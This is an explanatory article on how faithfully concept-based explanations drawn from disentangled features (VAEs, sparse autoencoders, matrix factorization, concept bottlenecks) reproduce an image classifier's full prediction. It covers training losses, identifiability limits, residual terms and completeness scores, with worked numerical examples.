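# How faithfully concepts from disentangled representations explain a model's full prediction

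## Concepts, disentangled features and what a faithful explanation must do

Concept-based explanations describe a machine learning model's predictions in terms of properties a person can name. A neural network that labels photographs computes with thousands of unnamed numbers, but a concept explanation might say that it chose "bedroom" because the image has a bed and a pillow in it. Many of the methods aim for a disentangled representation, in which each feature varies with only one concept, so that a person can name each feature. An explanation can be easy to read and still account for only a small part of what the model computed, so how much it accounts for has to be measured separately.

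### A model in two parts

An image classifier can be split in two at one of its inner layers. The layers before the split form an encoder g, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h = g(x), called activations. The rest of the model is a head f, which turns the activations into the output, so the whole model is f(g(x)). This notation follows *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025); other papers split the model the same way but use f and g for different parts. Many studies of vision models split just before the last layer, because f is then very simple. Each class has its own list of weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

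These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little except in comparison with the logits of the other classes. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a scene classifier has only three classes, and its logits for a photograph are 4 for bedroom, 3 for hotel room and 1 for kitchen. The probabilities are then about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. Bedroom is the winning class, and the full prediction is all three probabilities. In a language model the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the full prediction is a probability for every token that could come next.

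### Concepts, neurons and directions

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that assigns each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees of presence. For example, the presence of wheels may help explain why a classifier called an image a vehicle. For models that read tissue slides, the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists concepts that pathologists already look for, including necrosis, mitotic figures (cells caught dividing) and the tumor border.

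A concept in this sense is a property of the image, defined without reference to any network. A feature is one dimension or direction of a network's learned representation. It is a hypothesis that a given feature tracks "wheel", and it can be false even when all the images that activate the feature most strongly contain wheels.

The obvious candidate for a feature is a single neuron, one entry in the list h. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that early work found neurons that lined up with recognizable concepts. Researchers later found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous, which Cammarata describes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An explanation that cites this neuron doesn't show which of the two it detected.

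The leading account of such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that this could work if the network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, because the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones, which interfere with each other slightly. On this view, the natural unit is a direction across many neurons, and researchers have to find it. How mixed neurons are is now in dispute. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

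### What disentanglement requires

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, give the idea a mathematical form. They use two quantities from information theory: the entropy H(a), which measures how uncertain a is, and the mutual information I(a; b), which measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once one knows b. Write zᵢ for a feature and yₖ for a concept that people have defined in advance. Their conditions are:

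- The feature is informative: I(x; zᵢ) is large, so the feature carries a good deal about the image.
- The feature is separable from the rest: it shares no information with the other features, or I(zᵢ; all other z) = 0.
- The feature is interpretable: I(zᵢ; yₖ) = H(zᵢ) = H(yₖ), which means that the feature's value fixes the concept's value exactly, and the other way round.

Real data make it hard for features to be both independent of each other and perfectly matched to concepts. In Do and Tran's example, men in photographs often have both a beard and short hair. Features that track beards and hair perfectly therefore carry some information about each other, so they cannot be independent.

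These conditions relate the features to the image, to each other and to human labels, but none of them involves f. A representation could satisfy all of them for forty concepts while the head that makes the prediction depends on only two. Disentanglement is therefore a reason to expect readable features, but it is not evidence of what a prediction depends on. Consistent with this, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and lists disentanglement as one possible constraint alongside sparsity and monotonicity.

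### Where the features come from

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns features directly from the data. One network compresses each image into a short list of latent variables, giving each a range of likely values instead of a single number, and another network rebuilds the image from a sample of those values. Versions designed for disentanglement also push the latent variables towards statistical independence, in the hope that each will encode one factor of variation. To find out what a variable encodes, researchers change it alone and see what changes in the rebuilt image, such as the length of the hair or the angle of the face. Do and Tran warn that independent variables may not match the concepts people have. A VAE also contains no classifier, so explaining a prediction with its features requires first training a prediction head on them or connecting them to an existing model.

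Dictionary methods analyze a trained model without changing it. An older branch of these methods uses matrix factorization. In ICE, which Kůr and colleagues use as a worked example, the user picks a class, runs images of that class through g, and stacks the activations into a table with one row for each location in each image. The algorithm approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One holds a handful of directions, the candidate concepts, and the other records how much of each direction is present at each location. A person then names each direction by looking at the images where it is strongest.

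Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same idea with a far larger dictionary. An SAE rewrites the activations as a sum,

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each zᵢ says how strongly that feature is active. For any one input nearly all the z's are zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of neuroscience. The sum recovered at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the "≈" can hide a remainder of up to 35 percent. The paper is frank about this: it calls the set of features incomplete and concedes that rigorous methods for checking whether they capture the model's computation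 were lacking.

A concept bottleneck model has concepts built into its design. People label the training images with concepts as well as classes, and the network learns to predict the concepts first and then its answer from them. In the strict version that Kůr and colleagues define, g produces one number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and f receives only these numbers. A pathology model of this sort would estimate necrosis and mitotic figures before giving a diagnosis. A clinician could check those estimates, but someone would first have to pay for the concept labels. Looser versions give f a whole vector for each concept, which can carry information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. Kumar and Ahuja treat bottleneck models separately from the other methods because a bottleneck model is meant to replace the original black box and so does not explain it.

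### Faithfulness as a distance

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the model computes. To put a number on this, Kumar and Ahuja require a surrogate s, a rule that turns the explanation E(x) back into a predicted output. The error is the distance d between the two outputs, averaged over inputs:

error = average over x of d( f(g(x)), s(E(x)) )

An error of zero means that the surrogate always returns the model's output. For ICE or an SAE, the obvious surrogate rebuilds the activations from the features and passes them through f. Kůr and colleagues call the gap between this surrogate's output and the model's the fidelity error. They point out that if a "bed" feature gets credit for two points of the bedroom logit, those points are part of the rebuilt model's logit, which may differ from the original model's.

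Kumar and Ahuja prefer not to rebuild the activations. In their view, the surrogate represents the mental work a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction, and no reader can mentally compute half a network. Their measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum of concepts instead.

Interpretability, unlike faithfulness, is about whether people can understand an explanation, so assessing it requires studies with people. An explanation can be faithful without being interpretable. For example, a printout of the last layer's weights reproduces the output exactly, but most readers would learn nothing from it. Explanations can also look plausible without being faithful. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks, which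 have learned nothing. An explanation's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that it describes the model.

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much faithfulness an explanation can lose when it is made easier to read. They explained a scene classifier using a linear surrogate with up to 32 concepts, and varied how the explanation expressed each concept. With human yes-or-no labels, the easiest form to read, the explanation's output was on average 4.12 away from the model's scores for 20 types of scene. With unrestricted numbers, the average distance fell to 2.20. Some of that improvement may not reflect a better explanation because, as the paper suggests, an unrestricted number labelled "bed" could also carry information about other, unlabelled concepts.

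A large distance shows that an explanation is wrong, but even when the distance is small, the explanation may reach nearly the same outputs as the model from different variables. Rudin and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a proprietary score that influences parole and bail decisions in the United States. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model in which race was an important variable. According to Rudin and colleagues, it then wrongly inferred that race was important to COMPAS itself, even after accounting for age and criminal history.

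### Why the winning class is not enough

The choice of d matters as much as the choice of surrogate. In the photograph example, the model's logits for bedroom, hotel room and kitchen are 4, 3 and 1. If the surrogate returns 4, 1 and 3.9, bedroom still wins, so a test that compares only the winning classes gives the explanation a perfect score. But the surrogate's probabilities are about 51, 2.5 and 46 percent. It puts kitchen a close second where the model had hotel room, so the explanation is missing whatever the model used to rule out kitchens.

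In a deliberately extreme case, Kumar and Ahuja used the exact weight directions of an object classifier's last layer as the concepts and replaced each concept's importance with a random number. The surrogate still picked the same class as the model on 97.5 percent of images. Over all the classes, though, the rank correlation between the two sets of outputs was only 0.13, and the distance between the two sets of probabilities was 0.862, where 1 is the worst possible.

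The target also changes which concepts appear. When Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the yes-or-no explanation to all the class scores, the top concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow. When they fitted it to the winning class alone, the top concepts were cap, buffet and saucepan. The distance from the model's scores also rose from 4.12 to 60.43, but that increase should be read cautiously, because an explanation fitted only to the winning class isn't fitted to match the size of the other scores. The change in concepts is harder to dismiss. Across all the settings they tried, two explanations of the same scene typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts.

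Ramaswamy and colleagues say that an explanation matching only the predicted class can be useful to people who just want to know how a model reached a specific prediction. A developer looking for faults needs the explanation to match the other scores too. Comparing all the probabilities can still make an explanation look more faithful than it is, because softmax shrinks the low-scoring classes to almost nothing and hides errors among them. Comparing logits keeps those errors visible, but the scale of logits varies between models, and the predicted class counts no more than any other. Kumar and Ahuja therefore report both probability and logit comparisons.

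### Four ways to fall short

The most obvious failure is leaving out something the model used. For example, an explanation may include the bed and the pillow when the model also relied on the carpet or on something that has no name. If the missing part affects the output, the distance shows the omission.

An explanation can also include features that the model does not use. An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including directions to which f is insensitive. Suppose "window" lies along such a direction. The feature is present in h and tracks windows, but removing it would not change any logit. Including "window" in the explanation therefore does not change the distance, so the distance cannot be used to detect this error.

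The distance can also fail to detect features that mix concepts. If the feature named "bed" also responds to sofas, the sum over all features may still give exactly the right logits, but a reader who relies on the name will expect the wrong behavior on a picture of a living room.

Finally, an explanation may hold only for a weaker model. If a bottleneck model predicts from its concepts alone, those concepts explain its output exactly, at distance zero. But if it classifies fewer images correctly than an unrestricted network would, it is clearer but less accurate, and its concepts do not explain how the better network succeeds. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy, and cite concept bottleneck models among the designs that became much more interpretable without losing accuracy.

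## How the features are learned, and why the prediction is missing from the training goal

Variational autoencoders and sparse autoencoders learn their features by minimizing a loss, a number that falls as the features rebuild the data more accurately and efficiently. Neither loss includes the prediction that the features are later used to explain.

### The two losses

Researchers who want disentangled features often use the β-VAE, whose loss for an image x is

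loss(x) = −E[ log p(x | z) ] + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of latent values that the encoder assigns to the image, and E averages over samples from that distribution. The term −E[ log p(x | z) ] measures reconstruction error, which is low when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original image given those values. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The reference distribution p(z) is usually an independent bell curve for each latent variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

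The KL term penalizes latent variables for carrying information about the image. A variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the term. This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a variable with those values for every image carries no information about any of them. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. The training objective multiplies the penalty by β, so at β = 4 using the variable improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than about 9.3. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and researchers who want disentanglement set it higher.

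A sparse autoencoder works on an activation h instead of an image. It computes the strength of each feature as zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + cᵢ), where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and its loss is

loss(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty, raises the loss for every active feature, so most features stay at zero. The directions dᵢ need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ. The penalty also weakens features that should be active. If the best value for a lone feature is 3 and λ is 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is lowest at z = 2.5. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest strengths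 for each activation, set the rest to zero, and minimize only ‖h − ĥ‖².

None of these formulas include the head f, which turns activations into an output. If the reconstruction were perfect, this wouldn't matter, since f would return the same output for ĥ as for h. But real dictionaries reconstruct activations with some error, and the loss measures only the size of that error, not its effect on the output. Suppose a scene classifier's activations vary along two directions, brightness with a variance of 9 and carpet with a variance of 1, and f's output depends only on carpet. A dictionary with room for one feature minimizes its error by storing brightness, which explains 90 percent of the variance in the activations but none of the differences between predictions.

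Two papers differ on how much a small remainder matters. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *FACE* that a low reconstruction error doesn't control the predictions, because f can amplify a tiny error. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that when f is a single linear layer, a small error in the activations bounds the error in the logits. This is true, since a class's logit can change by at most the length of its weight list times the length of the error, but the bound can be loose. With weights of length 30, an error of length 0.1 could raise the hotel-room logit in the earlier example from 3 to 6. The probability of hotel room would then rise from 26 percent to about 88 percent, making it the winning class.

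### Why the data alone do not determine the features

Even a model that reproduces its data perfectly may have the wrong features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions m for which m(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of m(z) changes with every component of z (formally, ∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). A model that uses m(z) can generate the same images with the same frequencies as a model that uses z. Features that are disentangled with respect to one model are entangled with respect to the other.

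The simplest case is a rotation. Let z₁ be the size of an object and z₂ the color of the wall behind it, both with independent standard bell curves. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees gives the new variables

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent. A decoder that first rotates them back produces identical images. But changing u₁ alone now changes both the size and the wall. An algorithm that receives only images can't tell which pair of variables is the right one. The theorem also holds when the cloud isn't round, for example when the variables are uniformly distributed.

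Locatello and colleagues conclude that the task is possible only with assumptions about the model, to pick out one solution, and about the data, so that the chosen solution is the true one. Sparsity is one such assumption. A feature vector of (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1, but rotating it 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41, so an SAE has preferred axes. Whether these axes match the concepts a person would name depends on the data. If beds and pillows nearly always appear together, one feature for the pair can have a lower penalty than two separate ones.

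Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how much the assumptions built into existing methods help. They covered six VAE variants and seven data sets, with six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. Choosing the setting with the best score and rerunning it with a new seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7 percent of the time on the same data set and metric, but only 59.3 percent on a different data set. Computing the scores requires the true factors, so someone with unlabeled photographs could not use them to pick a good run. All seven data sets contained simple, toy-like images, so messy data is unlikely to explain the failures.

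### What labels and paired images add

Concept labels distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones directly, because they mark which images have large objects and which have small ones. Pairs of images can do the same with less information. If two images differ only in the size of the object, only z₁ changes between them in the original variables, but both u₁ and u₂ change in the rotated ones. A method that looks for a set of variables in which few change per pair will therefore favor the original axes.

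*Is Disentanglement All You Need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) used two collections of computer-generated shapes to compare concept bottleneck models, which learn from labels, with VAEs that learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts. Both approaches needed labels for almost 40 percent of the training images before they predicted concepts with more than 60 percent accuracy on average.

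The comparison also showed the effect of the reconstruction term. Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept "loud" if changing it changes many pixels. When they made an object's horizontal and vertical position louder, the VAE became significantly worse at learning the other three concepts, while the bottleneck model was affected much less. A concept's loudness does not necessarily reflect its importance. For example, a small mark on a scan could decide a diagnosis but would contribute little to a VAE's reconstruction error.

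They also tested a method that extracts concepts from the hidden layers of a trained classifier, and it had the opposite bias. With only 500 labeled images, it recovered what the classifier needed for its task, but it was less accurate on concepts that the task depended on less. Features from a classifier's activations therefore start closer to the prediction than features from pixels, but neither the VAE loss nor the SAE loss measures how close.

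### Adding the output to the training goal

Several methods put the output back into training. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, did so with mutual information. They divided a VAE's latent variables into a group u, which should affect the classifier, and a group v, which only helps to describe the images. Training maximizes

I(u; Y) + λ · D

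where Y is the output of the classifier under study (not the true class) and D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones. The added term I(u; Y) is large when knowing u removes most of the uncertainty about the output. Mutual information normally measures correlation, but here the latent variables are independent by design, so it equals the effect of setting u by hand. This causal reading depends on the paper's modeling assumptions.

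The method was first tested on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, with one variable in u and seven in v. Changing the variable in u opened or closed the loops that distinguish the digits, and this changed the output. Changing the other variables altered stroke thickness and slant but not the output. The second test used a classifier of t-shirts, dresses and coats, with two variables in u and four in v. Replacing a variable in u with a random value cut the classifier's accuracy significantly, while replacing one in v had a negligible effect. The method therefore separated the variables the classifier used from those it didn't, but it was less reliable for ranking them. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer noticed that, of the two variables in u, the one with more information about the output had the smaller effect when removed.

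Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, trained an image generator jointly with a set of "knobs," each meant to change one concept that affects a classifier. The user supplies an image, picks a knob and asks for a target probability t. If the classifier gives the altered image a probability p, the generator incurs the loss

−[ t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p) ]

which is lowest when p = t. Other terms keep the images realistic and close to the original. A further network, the disentangler, looks at the images before and after the change and guesses which knob caused it. The generator's loss rises when the guess is wrong, which discourages knobs that do the same thing.

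In one test, the classifier accepted a picture if the object was red or the floor was cyan, and DISSECT found one knob for each. The altered images received the intended classification 98.7 percent of the time. In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a smile detector on photographs in which the smiling people all had blond hair or bangs. One of DISSECT's knobs mainly turned the hair blond and the other added bangs, so the method exposed both biases. The paper includes no human study, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that every knob has a meaning or that DISSECT will find every bias.

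*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) introduces CLAP, which is itself a classifier, so there is no separate model to explain. CLAP adds the term log p(y | z_c) to a VAE's objective, where y is the true label and z_c are the latent variables that the classifier may use. The objective also trains a second encoder, which receives both the image and the label and shares the same decoder. Finally, it penalizes the number of variables in use. Taeb and colleagues prove that CLAP recovers the true concepts, up to their order and scale, and predicts as well as possible. The proof assumes unlimited, noise-free data, concepts that are independent once the label is known, and a distribution of concepts that changes enough from label to label.

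CLAP's accuracy was above 99 percent on three synthetic data sets, and changing a single variable visibly changed a single true factor. On chest X-rays, its accuracy was 0.903, against 0.898 for a comparable VAE classifier. CLAP also separated heart shape from lung shape, while the other model changed both together. Nobody knows the true factors behind an X-ray, so the evidence for this separation is people's reading of the images. When Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty on the number of variables, the model used some variables to draw the image and others to make the prediction, so a person inspecting the images would have been looking at variables the prediction didn't use.

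FACE applies the idea to matrix factorization. Like ICE, it approximates a table of activations A as strengths U times concept directions W. It adds a comparison of full predictions:

½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL( f(A) ‖ f(UW) )

where the KL term compares the probabilities after softmax. Bhusal and colleagues tested it with 25 concepts per class against ICE and CRAFT, a related factorization method that works on crops of images. On ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the KL divergence was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. FACE reconstructed the activations less accurately than ICE, with a mean squared error of 0.497 against 0.296. The method with the better reconstruction thus had the worse predictions, as the brightness example would suggest.

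A divergence of 0.220 is still substantial. Bhusal and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that the share of probability that moves between classes is at most √(KL/2). For 0.220, this limit is about 33 percentage points, a weak guarantee, although the actual shift may be much smaller. On a data set of celebrity faces with only four classes, the divergence was 0.021 and the limit about 10 points. On ImageNet, a weight λ of 10⁻⁵ improved faithfulness, but weights of 1,000 or more sharply reduced it.

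Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), the method of Akash and colleagues, has no output term in its training goal. A language model generates 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then estimates how strongly each concept is present at each location. LAD uses these scores as fixed strengths U and learns only the directions W, by reconstruction.

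Akash and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes using two scores. The deletion score is high if accuracy falls quickly when the most important concepts are removed, and the insertion score is high if accuracy recovers quickly when they are put back. "Agreement" in the table is the share of images for which the original and rebuilt activations give the same predicted class.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Agreement |
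|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| LAD | 0.902 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| CRAFT | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.976 |
| ICE | 0.545 | 0.907 | 0.997 |
| LAD with learned strengths | 0.507 | 0.942 | 1.000 |

LAD comes close to FACE on deletion without using the output in training, and it did better on retinal images, with 0.954 against 0.863. When Akash and colleagues let the algorithm learn the strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 while agreement stayed perfect. So a constraint other than an output term can also steer a factorization towards directions the classifier uses. But the comparison covers only winning classes, so it does not show whether LAD preserves the full prediction as well as FACE does.

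LAD's concept names can also be misleading. If a classifier relies on something the language model did not propose, such as a watermark, the reconstruction still has to account for it. It can do this by adding the watermark to the direction for a named concept that often appears with it.

End-to-end sparse autoencoders include the model's prediction in the training goal. During training, they replace the model's activations with their reconstruction and penalize any resulting change in the model's output.

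### Why matching the output does not separate concepts

None of these output terms alone makes a feature correspond to one concept. Both terms in FACE's objective depend on the factorization only through the rebuilt activation UW. Suppose an activation equals 2d₁ + d₂, where d₁ is the direction for bed and d₂ the direction for pillow. A dictionary with the directions e₁ = d₁ + d₂ and e₂ = d₁ rebuilds the same activation as e₁ + e₂, so the prediction and the KL term don't change, but e₁ mixes bed with pillow. FACE's non-negativity constraint would not rule out this mixture in images where bed is at least as strong as pillow, because the new strengths are also non-negative there.

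The information term of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues has the same weakness. Mixing the variables in u by any reversible function leaves I(u; Y) unchanged, because the originals can be recovered from the mixture. They say they aim to separate relevant from irrelevant factors, not to match each factor to one concept. Their analysis of a simple classifier that requires two conditions at once shows that the information term can even work against disentanglement. When it dominates, both learned directions point towards the region where both conditions hold, and only the term for matching the data makes them differ.

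When Taeb and colleagues trained CLAP on its predictive VAE objective alone, the features still predicted the label fully, but changing one feature changed several true factors together. The second encoder separated these factors, and this separation depended on having several informative labels. With a single label, CLAP recovered the concepts less well.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues included a baseline with the classifier term and several knobs but no disentangler. In the test with red objects and cyan floors, its images fell on the intended side of the boundary 99.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than DISSECT's. But both of its knobs controlled the same concept. A separate network trained to tell which knob had changed an image was right 45.3 percent of the time for the baseline and 100 percent for DISSECT. On the photographs of faces, the figures were 18.7 and 95.0 percent.

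One VAE designed for disentanglement had the reverse problem. The researchers had modified it to use the classifier's signal, and it scored 100 percent on telling the features apart, but its images fell on the intended side of the classifier's boundary only 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

Telling the knobs apart is also an easier test than matching each one to a concept. To make the classifier reject a picture with a red object on a cyan floor, a knob has to change both colors. DISSECT's knobs did this with different color combinations, so they could be told apart even though each one changed two concepts.

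## The part of the prediction that the features leave out

The part of an activation that the features do not reconstruct still reaches the head, so it can affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

### A worked example

Write the activation as h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the part that the features rebuild and e is the remainder. If the head is linear and wₖ is its list of weights for class k, the logit splits exactly in two (apart from the constant):

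wₖ·h = wₖ·ĥ + wₖ·e

Suppose a classifier has two classes, car and truck, and one photograph has the activation (3, 4, 2). The feature "wheel" lies along the first axis and "sky" along the second. The third axis has no feature, so ĥ = (3, 4, 0) and e = (0, 0, 2). With weights of (2, 0, 1) for car and (1, 0, 4) for truck, the logits break down like this:

| Class | Wheel | Sky | Remainder | Logit |
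|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Truck | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The model predicts "truck" with a probability of about 95 percent, from scores of 11 for truck and 8 for car. The features alone produce scores of 3 for truck and 6 for car, which gives "car" the same 95 percent probability. The features do well on reconstruction, recovering 25 of the 29 units of squared length, or 86 percent. But 16 of those 25 units come from "sky", which has a weight of zero for both classes.

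The features supply 75 percent of the car logit and 27 percent of the truck logit, but the predicted class depends on the gap between the logits. Truck leads by 3 because the features contribute −3 to the gap and the remainder contributes +6. Since these contributions have opposite signs, a single percentage for the features' share of the prediction would mean little. The remainder can also leave the prediction unchanged. If both classes had a weight of 4 on the third axis, the remainder would add 8 to each logit, and the probabilities would be the same with or without it.

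### The remainder in image classifiers

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, include the part of the prediction that the concepts leave out as an extra item in the explanation. Their method clusters activations from many image locations at the last hidden layer, after which the model is linear. The main directions of each cluster form one concept, so a concept is a multi-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction. The directions that no concept covers form a residual subspace, perpendicular to all the concepts. The contributions of the concepts and the residual subspace add up to the class logit, apart from the constant term.

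In an example image of a police van, the concepts looked like windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tires, and all of them raised the logit. The residual subspace, which mainly covered the background, was the only part that lowered it. Adding up only the concepts' contributions would therefore have overestimated the logit.

MCD also has a completeness score for each class:

completeness = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

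Here w is the weight list of the class and w⊥ is the part of it that lies in the residual subspace. In the worked example, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 80 percent for car and 1 − 16/17, or about 6 percent, for truck. The low score for truck reveals a problem that the 86 percent figure did not show. But the formula uses only the weights. A residual direction with a large weight lowers the score even if no image activates it, and one with a small weight can still determine a prediction if its activation is large enough.

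Two models with the same architecture can score very differently. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", a standard ResNet50, a common image classifier, scored 0.89, while a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure scored only 0.49. The newer model was also more accurate, with 84 percent versus 80 percent on ten ImageNet classes. Across those classes, 30 concepts covered less of the newer model than three covered of the older one. A number of concepts that is enough for one model may therefore be far too small for a newer version.

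To reach a score of 0.5 on the newer model, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, while a variant with single-direction concepts needed 146.7. Each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, however, so these counts overstate how much simpler its explanations are. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object that people can find MCD's explanations difficult to understand. They developed a follow-up that aims to make the concepts clearer while keeping the exact sum.

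At earlier layers the rest of the model is not linear, and no such sum exists. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score that works at any layer. It measures how much of the model's accuracy the concepts can recover:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the model's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. To get A_concepts, one turns the concept scores back into activations, runs the rest of the model on them, and checks the answers against the true labels:

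A_concepts = max over r of P[ y = top class of f(r(c(x))) ]

In this formula, c(x) contains the concept scores, which measure how closely each part of the input matches each concept direction, with weak matches set to zero. The true label is y, and r maps concept scores to activations. Trying every possible r is impossible, so Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network to serve as r.

Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 on a film review classifier with 90 percent accuracy. If chance is 50 percent, the concepts alone were right about 89 percent of the time. Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of reviews. The classifier's average score, where higher means more positive, started at 0.516. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the most positive one. This shows that the model responds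 to these concepts, which could not be concluded from the completeness score alone.

Completeness doesn't rise steadily as concepts are added. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" if an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Completeness is 1 with all the concepts but 0 if any single one is missing, because the rest leave "yes" and "no" equally likely.

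The completeness score can be high even when the concepts leave something out, because the map r can fill in what they lack. Suppose that in the car and truck data, "wheel" is always below 4 for trucks and above 4 for cars. Then r can learn to set the third axis to 2 whenever "wheel" is low. The rebuilt model predicts "truck" for the photograph, and completeness can reach 1, even though the explanation omits whatever the third axis detects.

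*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that makes this limitation easy to see. Take a single yes-or-no concept c and a model with two possible answers, and write both as +1 or −1. The accuracy term becomes

½ + ½ · Σ |average answer when c = ℓ| · P(c = ℓ)

where the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. Suppose half the images contain wheels, and the model answers "vehicle" for 90 percent of the images with wheels and 20 percent of those without. The average answers are 0.8 and −0.6, and the formula gives 0.85. This is simply how often someone would guess the model's answer correctly from the concept. A concept that the model ignores would score just as well if it appeared in the same images.

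ELUDE, an earlier method from the group behind *UFO*, keeps a person's labels and the leftover information apart. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, imitate a classifier with the sum of two linear models:

scores = W_A · (labelled attributes) + W_F · (the classifier's own activations)

The attributes are yes-or-no labels assigned by people, such as "sky" or "bed". Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the attributes first, with a penalty that keeps the list short, and then fit the second part to what is left. If both parts were trained together, the second could copy the classifier's last layer, and the attributes would have no role in the explanation. They also restrict the second part to a few combinations of activations, which serve as unlabelled features.

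The table gives the share of images on which the explanation picked the same class as the classifier.

| Classifier | Attributes alone | With unlabelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor scenes | 95.7% | not needed |
| 16 types of scene | 46.2% | over 75% with 8 |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | 29.4% | over 80% with 8 |
| Birds, standard ResNet18 | 26.6% | over 80% with 32 |

The scene classifiers were trained on one collection of photographs and the explanations were fitted to another, so even a linear model using all the activations could not match the classifiers' predictions perfectly. It matched 97.7 percent of them with two classes and 78.0 percent with 16. Relative to those limits, the attributes explain nearly all of the two-class classifier's predictions but only about 59 percent of the 16-class classifier's.

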